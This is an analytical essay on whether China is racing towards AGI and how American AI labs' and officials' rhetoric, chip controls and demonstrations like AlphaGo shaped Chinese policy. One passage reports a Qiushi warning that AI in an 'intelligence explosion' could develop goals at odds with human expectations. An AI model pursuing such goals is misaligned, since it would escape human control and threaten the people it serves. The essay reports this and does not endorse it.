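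ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic, especially on government policy, though it warns that the question is framed as if China were a single actor, when founders, investors and officials want different things. It counts people as believers in AGI only if they expect AI to surpass humans in essentially all relevant domains within years, so Chinese officials could fall short of that standard and still want AGI eventually.

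Chan reaches a similar view by looking at what Chinese companies sell. He finds them racing to make models cheaper to run, to win users abroad by giving models away, and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. He treats Liang and Wu as exceptions because they talk about AGI. His evidence clearly shows where Chinese companies were succeeding, but it is less informative about what they would do with ten times as many chips.

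A remark by Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now leads AI research at Tencent, suggests that chips are only part of the explanation. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that people in China still prefer "safer problems". They can usually reproduce something within months once others have proved that it works, but few will take on a problem that may have no solution, such as giving AI long-term memory. Labs that work this way are set up to follow a leader closely.

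### CSET's case for a race

CSET makes the most detailed case that China is working seriously towards AGI. For *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), it searched hundreds of Chinese and English papers from 2018 to 2022 for work towards AGI. Most of the AI papers were about routine applications, but a "significant body" dealt with what CSET calls precursor technologies. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "must be taken seriously". In a short summary, it adds that the research aims to reproduce reasoning, creativity, common sense and even emotion, and that scholars work under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage".

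The method gives good evidence that many capable Chinese scientists study general intelligence, but little evidence that China is racing to build it. Scientists in most countries with strong computer science departments write papers on reasoning and common sense, so the finding would be more informative if compared with a count of American or British papers made in the same way. The papers were also public, which is not what one would expect from a government trying to build AGI first.

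CSET's second study, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), makes a bolder claim than the first. It calls DeepSeek's success "confirmation" that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, a goal it attributes to the Chinese government as well as to DeepSeek. The note supporting this sentence cites DeepSeek's description of itself on a website and the earlier study of research papers. This is decent evidence about DeepSeek, but it includes nothing about the government that CSET hadn't already published.

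The rest of the study uses Chinese government notices, newspapers and institute websites to document an unusual AI project in Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a shared AI platform for local industry. The following year a second institute opened under Peking University to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that officials could use to test policies and monitor crowds. Zhu Songchun, its chief scientist, believes that AI will become general only by acting in an environment and learning from it, as people do, and not by training on internet text. He hopes Wuhan will be that environment. China's main science funding agency supports related work, and Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project nationwide if it succeeds.

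The translation problem comes up here too. In a single sentence, they translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "general artificial intelligence" in the Wuhan platform's name and as "AGI" in the description of its purpose. The platform's immediate aim was to bring AI into Wuhan's factories, laboratories and shops. If they had written "general-purpose AI" both times, the sentence would have described a regional industrial policy. That translation would be wrong for Zhu, though, who does want to build a human-like mind.

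Wuhan's computing capacity is modest by American standards. Its AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). One Nvidia H100, a standard American training chip at the time, runs at about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for AI training. If Wuhan counts petaflops the same way, its centre was equivalent to about 400 H100s. All the city's computing centres together were due to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, the most of any Chinese city but less than a third of the capacity of one 100,000-chip American cluster.

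Hannas and colleagues would answer that China may not need giant clusters, because its scientists are trying several routes to AGI and some use far less computing power. This is a fair objection to inferring China's intentions from its chips alone. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30% to 40% of Chinese government spending on AGI goes to such alternatives. He based the estimate on the number of funding items in official documents and said that nobody knows the exact sums. But routes that use little computing power have a long record of failure, and funding several at once looks more like ordinary research policy than a race. Qian complains that Americans who fear Chinese AI mistake "ambitions as achievements" and treat single examples as typical. Zhu's plans for Wuhan could easily be misread both as an achievement and as typical of Chinese AI.

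### What a secret programme would leave behind

All these readings rest on public documents, and a government that wanted to win an AGI race might hide the effort. But a large secret project leaves signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, guessed that the Americans were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A Chinese AGI project as large as the American bomb project would need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, and many of the country's best researchers, who would stop publishing.

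Some invented numbers show how much the lack of public evidence for a secret programme should count. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has one. If the programme would be large, with a 70% chance of leaving visible traces by now, finding none should lower the estimate to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.8), or about 7%. If it would be small, with only a 20% chance of leaving traces, the estimate should fall only to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.8), or about 17%. Public evidence can nearly rule out a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it can do very little to rule out a hundred researchers in a military laboratory or a closed team inside a company.

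The visible signs of secrecy are mixed evidence of a race to AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Beijing believes happened to Huawei's Meng Wanzhou. Either a race to AGI or a wish to guard trade secrets during a technology dispute would explain this advice. The Journal reported that the advice also covered robotics, which fits the trade-secrets explanation better.

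But Chinese labs work far more openly than a secret weapons program like the Manhattan Project did. They publish technical reports and give away most of their leading models. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a public summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where the heads of rival labs discussed their own weaknesses on stage. A well-known technology blogger published a transcript of about 40 pages.

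The claim that China's government was racing to AGI therefore looks exaggerated for 2023 to 2025, when race talk took hold in Washington. Several Chinese companies did want AGI, and the state supported AI generously. But officials had not pooled the chips, created a central AGI project or told the bureaucracy to hurry, and the official explanation of the Politburo's one worrying phrase gave it an ordinary meaning. On this evidence, the critics' claim probably meets Merton's first condition for the government, but it does not for DeepSeek, whose founder was aiming at AGI regardless of what Americans said about him.

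### Whether the aims changed in 2026

Chinese companies became more explicit about their aims during 2026. In June Tang, Zhipu's CEO, told Elon Musk on X that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In an internal letter of 11 July, he announced that Zhipu would spend two years pursuing AGI directly rather than short-term profit. As OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* describes the letter, the two years are more a period of effort than a predicted arrival date, although one of the article's headings says AGI is two years away. Tang also defines AGI more ambitiously than most, as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

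He wants models that write their own code, prepare their own data and train themselves. He believes American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips for this purpose. Borrowing from a Google DeepMind paper, he argues that even if a single model never got past human level, increasing the number of copies tenfold each year would produce 100 million in five years. (That implies starting with 1,000.) Since the copies could share everything they learned, he thinks that together they would amount to a superintelligence.

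In September Zhipu said that about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system". The same week, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. At the first stage an AI carries out improvements that engineers designed, and by the last it keeps refining the methods of improvement. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that the researchers gave no timetable and called for strict safeguards, including tests before each update is deployed. By November Zhipu's founder, Tang, was calling self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI while warning of new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI,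 but Z.ai founder warns of limits*.

This is a change from early 2025, when ChinaTalk pointed out that no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion. Self-improvement also matters more than another statement of ambition, because the winner-take-all argument depends on it.

Officials' statements changed less, and mostly towards caution. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would be a first step away from openness. That month Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese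 AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it contained no call for anyone to slow down.

The *Qiushi* warning counts against the view that Beijing regards superintelligence as science fiction. ChinaTalk's Believer argued in 2025 that nobody worries about catastrophe from AI without believing in very powerful AI, and leaders who come to believe in an intelligence explosion might decide to start one before their rivals do. Gao Wen, now a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong late in the year that development comes first. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* quotes him as opposing limits based only on fear, though he would restrict systems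 that might change their own goals.

jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence. If that is right, most of them expect a very valuable product rather than a weapon that ends the contest, and Tang is ahead of his peers. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would take notice if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources while changing their tone. The tone has begun to change, but Zhipu's share for its models and self-training is about $3 billion, less than 0.5% of what the four American companies announced for the same year.

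## How Chinese officials and AI companies have responded

In early 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would "not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In a ChinaTalk debate between two invented characters, the Skeptic takes this as a sign that China isn't racing, while the Believer dismisses it as "diplomatic rhetoric" meant to avoid frightening American policymakers further.

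The Believer's suspicion applies to most of what Chinese officials say on this subject. China wants the United States to lift its chip controls and other countries to take its side, so its officials would call for cooperation and accuse the Americans of confrontation whether or not China was racing to build AGI. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they believe, but better evidence of whether they notice what American labs say, what they object to, and whether they tell their own people something different.

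### Replies to the US government

Chinese officials mostly respond to American actions. When the Biden administration tightened its controls on AI exports in January 2025, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised "resolute actions" to protect Chinese companies. He also said that AI should not be "a game for wealthy nations and individuals", according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. That remark was partly meant for other developing countries, which he said the American policy would hold back along with China.

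In 2026 the dispute turned to distillation. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported that in April Guo called American accusations about AI labs' intellectual property "utterly groundless". In July the commerce ministry responded to American threats of investigations and sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET's introduction to the translated statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true only if Chinese companies distil other models, so the statement reads more like a legal defence than a description of what the labs do. In September the ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's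 *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Xi Jinping made a milder version of the complaint at the July conference in Shanghai, where he objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

These responses address rules and accusations, and barely mention race talk itself. Hu Dingkun (2026) addressed it directly that July in *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a column in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. He was answering two Americans. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had called the United States the "superhero" of AI and China the "supervillain". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said that the biggest risk in AI was a Chinese lead, ahead of safety or unemployment. Hu thought such remarks were meant to make further restrictions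 on China look legitimate, and American critics say much the same about the labs.

Hu Dingkun read American safety measures in the same way. By his account, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, which for a time kept all foreigners from using them, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. He called the safety reasons a cover for keeping other countries behind. As in a security dilemma, Americans could defend these steps as caution, while a Chinese newspaper portrayed them as moves in the race. But Hu could have reached that view without hearing any race talk, because the controls did shut China out.

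### Replies to Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have drawn more Chinese replies than any other American lab. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies are based. It argued that such companies can be forced to share data or work with intelligence services, according to Ming Pao's *Anthropic擴大限制華企用旗下AI* (2025). An Anthropic executive expected the ban to cost the company more than $100 million in revenue.

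Guo replied that he did not know the details, but that China opposed politicising technology and trade and turning them into weapons. He had said nearly the same about the export controls in January. His stock answer to a reporter gives little sign that Anthropic had alarmed anyone in the ministry. The state press was ruder. A Global Times report by Li Meng, *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, used the words "commercial hype" in its headline.

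The next complaint was about timing. In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start government talks on AI. On 14 May Anthropic published its paper with two scenarios for 2028, in one of which the United States keeps a 12-to-24-month lead and dominates AI rule-making. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue.

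On 30 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. As a condition for the coming talks, it demanded that the United States first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, which partly addressed the demand, but Guo did not mention the promise when he replied.

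Chinese anger at Anthropic is poor evidence about the effect of its rhetoric, because the company has also done more against Chinese AI than its competitors have, including lobbying for chip controls and refusing to serve Chinese-owned customers. Those actions would probably have annoyed Beijing even if Anthropic had spoken politely about China.

### 12 to 14 September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. An article on the dangers of AI by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, appeared the same weekend. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) dates Chen's article to Saturday, while Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* says the magazine *Zhongguo Wangxin* posted it on Sunday. Chen is very unlikely to have been answering Amodei on either date, because a minister's signed article usually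 takes longer than a day to prepare and the Chinese text gives user figures for June.

Chen listed six risks:

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos, AI-written posts and automated accounts to threaten the political system.
2. AI is making cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign spies can use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users of foreign AI products leak more of it.
4. Certain countries, by which he meant the United States, use their lead and the excuse of national security to hold others back.
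5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions strain a legal system that can't keep up.
6. AI is changing how wars are fought, with the conflict between Iran and the American and Israeli forces as his example.

Under the second risk, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI. He was reacting there to what American labs had built, and under the fourth risk to Washington's export controls. The article shows that a member of China's leadership follows the American labs closely, but not that their speeches worry him.

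World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls Chen's article Beijing's most senior and most detailed statement so far on the security risks of AI. It adds that Chen seemed more concerned about foreigners using AI to subvert Communist Party rule than about AI escaping human control. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interpreted Chen's article as a red line drawn before the talks with Washington, signaling that China would not compromise on political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

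Global Times answered Amodei on Sunday 13 September. Beijing Daily's reprint from that afternoon, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), opens by comparing his proposal to a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody gains, and says the proposal tore the disguise off some people in American technology. According to HK01's summary, *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, Global Times accepted that rapid progress in AI brings real safety problems, including loss of control, and that all countries share them. It objected to the measures Amodei wanted against China, on chips, distillation and the theft of models. It said that talking about global safety while trying to contain China was a delusion, and that cutting China off would make a loss of control more likely.

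The commentary also likened the essay to "Pax Silica", a US government initiative that it said excludes China. It thus treated a company chief's plan as part of Washington's policy. In the assurance game, a lab's words can start a race only if Beijing treats them this way. But the plan was a poor guide to US policy that Sunday, when Trump, in Ireland, dismissed the slowdown that Amodei had asked for. NDTV and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* report that he said "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would never happen, and that the United States should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins".

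Speaking in Chinese on Monday 14 September, Guo criticised *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi* ("spreading all kinds of threat narratives"), according to the business news outlet Yicai, which took the text from CCTV. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* keeps "threat narratives" in English, while Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) uses "fear-mongering". That word in English reports can make Guo sound dismissive of Amodei's fears about AI.

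The question he was answering also differs between versions. United Daily News' *狠踩大陸AI發展？* reports that a Reuters reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage could be a security risk. In the CCTV version, the question is only about American AI companies calling China's AI development a threat. Guo was probably objecting to the portrayal of China as a danger. He took no position on slowing down.

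His answer is the closest to official Chinese support for the critics' case, since he said that threat narratives disrupt the governance of AI. But a government that dislikes being called a threat would say this whether or not it was true. Beijing also remained willing to talk after the essay. On 28 September, after the Trump–Xi summit, Guo said that China was willing to keep in touch through the new government dialogue on AI, according to China Review News.

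### How Chinese writers use American race talk

Race talk could help people in China who oppose caution, as an example from Hu Xijin shows. On 13 September Hu, a former editor of Global Times with a large following, told his readers what Americans had been saying. By his account, a deputy director of the CIA had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for spying, and a report from the think tank CNAS had discussed destroying Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. He also said that David Sacks had given the United States only three to six months to act, and that Bessent had said twice at one event that there would be no tomorrow for America if China won.

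The next day Hu Xijin (2026) wrote about Amodei in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*. He believed Amodei really wanted to reduce the risks of AI, but he called the slowdown a "cage" for Chinese AI and told readers not to lower their guard. He described Amodei as the most anti-China figure in American AI and remarked that even Altman had not publicly attacked China's open models. Hu, a Chinese nationalist, evidently distinguishes between American labs, so a lab that changed its tone might be received differently.

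These columns fit the critics' account, because Hu Xijin cites American alarm as a reason to distrust a proposal for caution. They also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of rhetoric. Hu's evidence against Amodei starts with Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls, and Hu could have objected to that even if Amodei had never mentioned democracy or danger. Most of the alarming remarks Hu lists came from officials and a think tank, not from the labs.

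Hu Xijin concludes that the pursuit of AGI is an American mistake that China was wise to avoid. He compares American AI to a huge head on a feeble body, expensive to run and short of useful work, and praises China for putting AI into banks, factories, power grids and hospitals. This conclusion is harder for the critics to explain, because a nationalist commentator like Hu would probably demand a race to superintelligence if American talk were drawing China into one.

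Chinese specialists sound calmer. In September 2025 Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in the state newspaper China Daily that countries and companies promote whichever account of AI's risks suits their interests. The argument applies to Beijing's account as well as Anthropic's. Dong thought the contest over what counts as a risk might even help governments learn about an uncertain technology.

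Others worry more about what the United States does than about what Americans say. In March 2026 Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that the American armed forces' growing use of AI could set off a global arms race. He was responding to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the AI lab that Chinese state media attack most. The government had told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, because the company would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

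Specialists in Beijing can learn what Americans think about AGI from direct talks as well as from essays. The Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. In June 2026 the centre published a collection of papers on the two countries' AI policies, including one that compares their paths to AGI. Some contributors to the collection had taken part in the talks.

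This evidence doesn't settle the question, because no Chinese policy paper has come to light that cites Amodei's or Aschenbrenner's essays as a reason to pursue AGI. Chinese officials do much of their arguing in private, so the lack of such a paper means less than it would in Washington, where hearings and leaks are common.

### The companies' silence

China's AI companies have left most of the arguing to the government and the press. As far as is known, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot have not publicly replied to Amodei's essay. China's commerce ministry gave the official answer to the American charge that Moonshot had copied American models.

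Chinese AI companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Hu Dingkun reports that Chinese models handle more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to many models, and that Microsoft, Airbnb and Coinbase have looked into using them. A company with American customers has little to gain from a public quarrel about who is threatening whom. It would also be risky for a Chinese founder to take a position on relations with the United States before the foreign ministry had.

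Chinese founders sometimes borrow from American labs when they talk about AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Tang Jie describing Zhipu's research as "around superintelligence and superalignment", the second term being OpenAI's name for its work on controlling AI smarter than people. Tang had picked up OpenAI's goals and some of its worries, which suggests that Chinese labs learn from what American labs say about the technology, but not that they are responding to what those labs say about China. Yan Junjie of MiniMax, another Chinese lab, compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s, a comparison that suggests endurance more than speed.

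Chinese researchers at American labs are among the people who hear American race talk most directly. Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic in 2025 (and is not the Tencent scientist of the same name), reportedly gave the company's statements about China as one of his reasons. If so, the talk contributed to Anthropic losing a researcher in a field that has few of them. One resignation doesn't show how many others felt the same way.

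### What officials say at home and abroad

Chinese announcements can give a misleading picture of how much China needs American chips, as they did in September 2025. Just before a trade call between Trump and Xi, the authorities reportedly banned companies from buying one of Nvidia's chips, Alibaba presented its own new chip on state television, and Huawei promised a cluster of more than 520,000 AI chips. Sacks concluded that "China is not desperate for our chips."

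Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* argued that he had been fooled. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of memory, and analysts expected China's main supplier to make enough the following year for at most 300,000 of Huawei's existing chips. At the same time, China was asking the United States to relax its limits on that memory. The article suggested that the announcements may have been a bluff to get Washington to offer better chips. This is a guess about motives, but the request for memory is hard to reconcile with the claim of independence. Chinese officials' requests in negotiations are probably better evidence of what they want than their announcements.

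Chinese officials can sound more competitive when addressing their own people than when addressing foreigners. Ding, speaking to foreigners, talked of avoiding unrestrained competition. Chen, writing in Chinese for a Chinese magazine, called AI "the main battlefield" of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers. He told readers to watch for the risks but also to seize the initiative, and asked for more research on chips and algorithms. China Daily's English report on his article, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), calls AI only "a key area of global technological competition".

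The Believer was therefore right that China's leaders sound more competitive at home. Chen's article is also a kind of race talk, and anyone in Washington looking for proof of Chinese ambition could quote it as Hu Xijin quotes Bessent. But the contest Chen describes is over cyberattacks, spying, chips and weapons, and the six risks he lists don't include America reaching superintelligence first.

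Private conversations would be better evidence of what officials and their advisers believe, though little of what they say there becomes public. In a comment under ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, a reader who had taken part in unofficial US–China talks on AI reported meeting more skeptics than believers, but called the experience "hardly dispositive".

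## Whether words, chip controls or AI progress move Chinese policy

Budgets and regulations are harder to fake than speeches, so they are a better guide to what influences Chinese policy. One view, between the critics' and the defenders', is that the rivalry is real but company talk matters little compared with American chip controls, visible progress in AI and China's own economic aims.

Few people put it exactly that way, but several specialists make parts of the argument. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". In The Cairo Review, the China technology analyst Paul Triolo mostly blames the chip controls, although he also calls the race to AGI a self-fulfilling prophecy. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology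 controls and China's responses.

If this view is right, Chinese policy should change after new controls, striking demonstrations of AI or economic trouble at home, and should barely change after speeches. Five episodes allow a rough check.

### Star Wars and the 863 programme

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Chinese officials then disagreed for three years over whether a poor country should spend heavily on cutting-edge technology. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists had a mutual friend deliver a proposal directly to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space* calls this "an end run around the bureaucracy". Two days later Deng told officials to decide without delay. This led to the 863 programme, a state research effort named after the year and month of the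 proposal.

Kulacki (2017) treats the 863 Program as China's answer to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Chinese accounts describe broader causes. Liu Zhaohui (2019), in *863计划*, lists SDI alongside Europe's Eureka research programme and a ten-year Japanese technology plan, as does the Shanghai broadcaster Kankanews. According to Liu, the scientists argued that money can't buy real high technology and that a country that started late would struggle to recover. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, names no foreign programme and cites only the challenge of a "new technology revolution and competition".

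The historian Julian Gewirtz found that the thinking behind the 863 programme began well before the scientists wrote their letter. His study, *The Futurists of Beijing* (2019), draws on leaked Chinese documents and the papers of Alvin Toffler, an American writer of bestsellers about the future who lectured in Beijing in January 1983. Toffler's book *The Third Wave* predicted that new technologies would replace industrial society, and he thought developing countries might find a new route to technological power. That October, China's premier, Zhao Ziyang, recommended this idea to officials and began work on a response to the "New Technological Revolution". When the scientists' letter arrived, Deng gave the job to Zhao. Zhao lost power in 1989 after opposing martial law, and a widely used Chinese source prints Deng's note without Zhao's name. The omission makes the programme look more like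 a sudden decision by Deng than it was.

Nearly a third of the spending went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology, which doesn't look like a copy of SDI. Zhao discussed space weapons with the officials in charge, but he wanted that research to help Chinese technology in general, and he told scientists that advanced technology had to serve the economy.

SDI and the other foreign programmes explain the urgency better than the contents. Xinmin Weekly (2019) reports that Wang Ganchang, one of the four scientists, hesitantly suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leaders approved 10 billion yuan for work they expected to take about 15 years. That was about 670 million a year, more than three times what he had suggested.

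Toffler helped to change Chinese policy with words alone, so foreign words can matter in Beijing. But he was offering a route to growth to a premier who was looking for one. If American AI executives have had a similar influence, it has more likely come from their promises about what AGI will do for an economy than from their warnings about China.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. That October the US government published reports on the future of AI and on a national research strategy. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, in May 2017. China's State Council issued its national AI plan on 20 July that year, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

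Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that the AlphaGo matches had spurred politicians to invest in the technology, according to CNAS (2017). Such direct testimony about motives is rare, but the advisers worked in the field that received the money and may have favoured this explanation. The match against Ke Jie took place two months before China published its national plan with targets for 2030. That was probably too late to do more than add publicity, since such a plan takes longer than two months to draft.

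Other governments' plans may also have influenced China's, and Chinese officials later heard that they did. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a briefing that lists the national AI strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia just before it mentions China's. The briefing came after China's plan, so it is better evidence of how officials explained the plan than of what persuaded them to write it.

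When the Chinese government set targets for AI, it was partly joining a boom that had begun without it. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* says that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes a country full of AI conferences, self-driving car projects and chatbot start-ups by the summer of 2017.

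DeepMind influenced Beijing by winning at Go. American companies' talk of a race with China can't have had much influence at that point, because Altman was still making his claims to American officials in private.

The Chinese plan then alarmed Americans. The Council on Foreign Relations published an article that called the match against Lee China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that the United States now needed a similar surge of attention and money. A demonstration by a Google lab had helped to prompt the Chinese plan, so the two countries can evidently get into a spiral without a lab chief telling either of them that it is in a race.

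Something similar happened after ChatGPT's release. Within five months, the Politburo had adopted the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence"). The essays that Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner published in 2024 had no comparable effect on any public Chinese document, and China's main AI plan of 2025 was about applications.

### Chips after October 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls. It set up a state chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second of about 204 billion in 2019. A third, set up in May 2024, was 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion).

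The second fund was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown in the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so only about an eighth of it was above the earlier trend. Two funds are weak evidence of a trend, and the second came after the United States began acting against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, so American pressure may already have raised it. But the figures don't suggest that the 2022 controls created China's ambition.

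The controls seem to have had more effect on how China uses its chips and whose chips it buys. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments on the new Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that the controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has. The plan would send computing jobs to underused data centres, stop local officials from building badly planned ones, and move organisations onto the large cloud companies' services. About 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer thinks the state can do a lot to reduce wasted computing capacity but little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips.

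The government is also giving buyers financial reasons to avoid foreign chips. Charles Sun of Yale reports in the same collection that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. According to Triolo, big banks were starting to lend more to technology companies, with some aiming for growth of about 30%.

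A simple comparison of Chinese policy before and after October 2022 can't show that the chip controls caused any change, because ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks later. Triolo points out that China wrote its previous Five-Year Plan before both events. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the old one (another count of the new plan is 30). Either the controls or the chatbots could explain the increase.

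The contents of China's policies are better evidence of what caused them than their dates are. The preference for domestic chips points to the controls, or to the older wish for independence that they strengthened. A government that was merely excited by ChatGPT would want the best chips on the market, which are American, and would have no reason to steer its own companies towards weaker ones. The push for applications, such as AI agents in town halls and hospitals, points to progress in AI and to China's economic needs, because losing access to chips would lead a government to subsidise chip factories but give it no particular reason to promote those uses.

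By May 2025, Beijing had also restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which The Cairo Review treats as a response to the American controls. Triolo says that Eric Schmidt, who had led the commission that asked for tighter controls, "now basically admits" that the controls sped up China's technological progress.

DeepSeek, the usual example of that speeding up, is a fairly weak example. When it released its R1 model in January 2025, apparently without American chips that the controls covered, many people concluded that scarcity had forced the company to be ingenious. But *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that a US House committee found DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through middlemen in Singapore. If the committee is right, DeepSeek's success shows that the controls leaked, and is weaker evidence of what they provoked. Huawei's effort to rebuild the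 whole AI chip supply chain inside China is better evidence, because a company that could still buy freely from abroad would be unlikely to attempt it.

### What happened when Washington relented

If Beijing only mirrored American pressure, its drive for self-reliance should have softened when the pressure eased. The United States has eased it twice.

The earlier case involved the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the Biden administration's limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips, and Trump relented that summer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the United States would sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

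The word "addicted" recalled the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century. Phenomenal World reports that the remark so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips, although accounts differ on whether the ban covered all of them.

Lutnick's remarks are the best example of American words changing Chinese policy on AI. China responded quickly, and against the commercial interest of Chinese developers, who wanted the chips. But Beijing had its own chip industry to protect and may have welcomed an excuse. The remarks also pushed China away from Nvidia rather than towards AGI. And Lutnick was a member of the government describing the purpose of a policy he was carrying out, so his words were better evidence of American intentions than anything Altman or Amodei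 could say.

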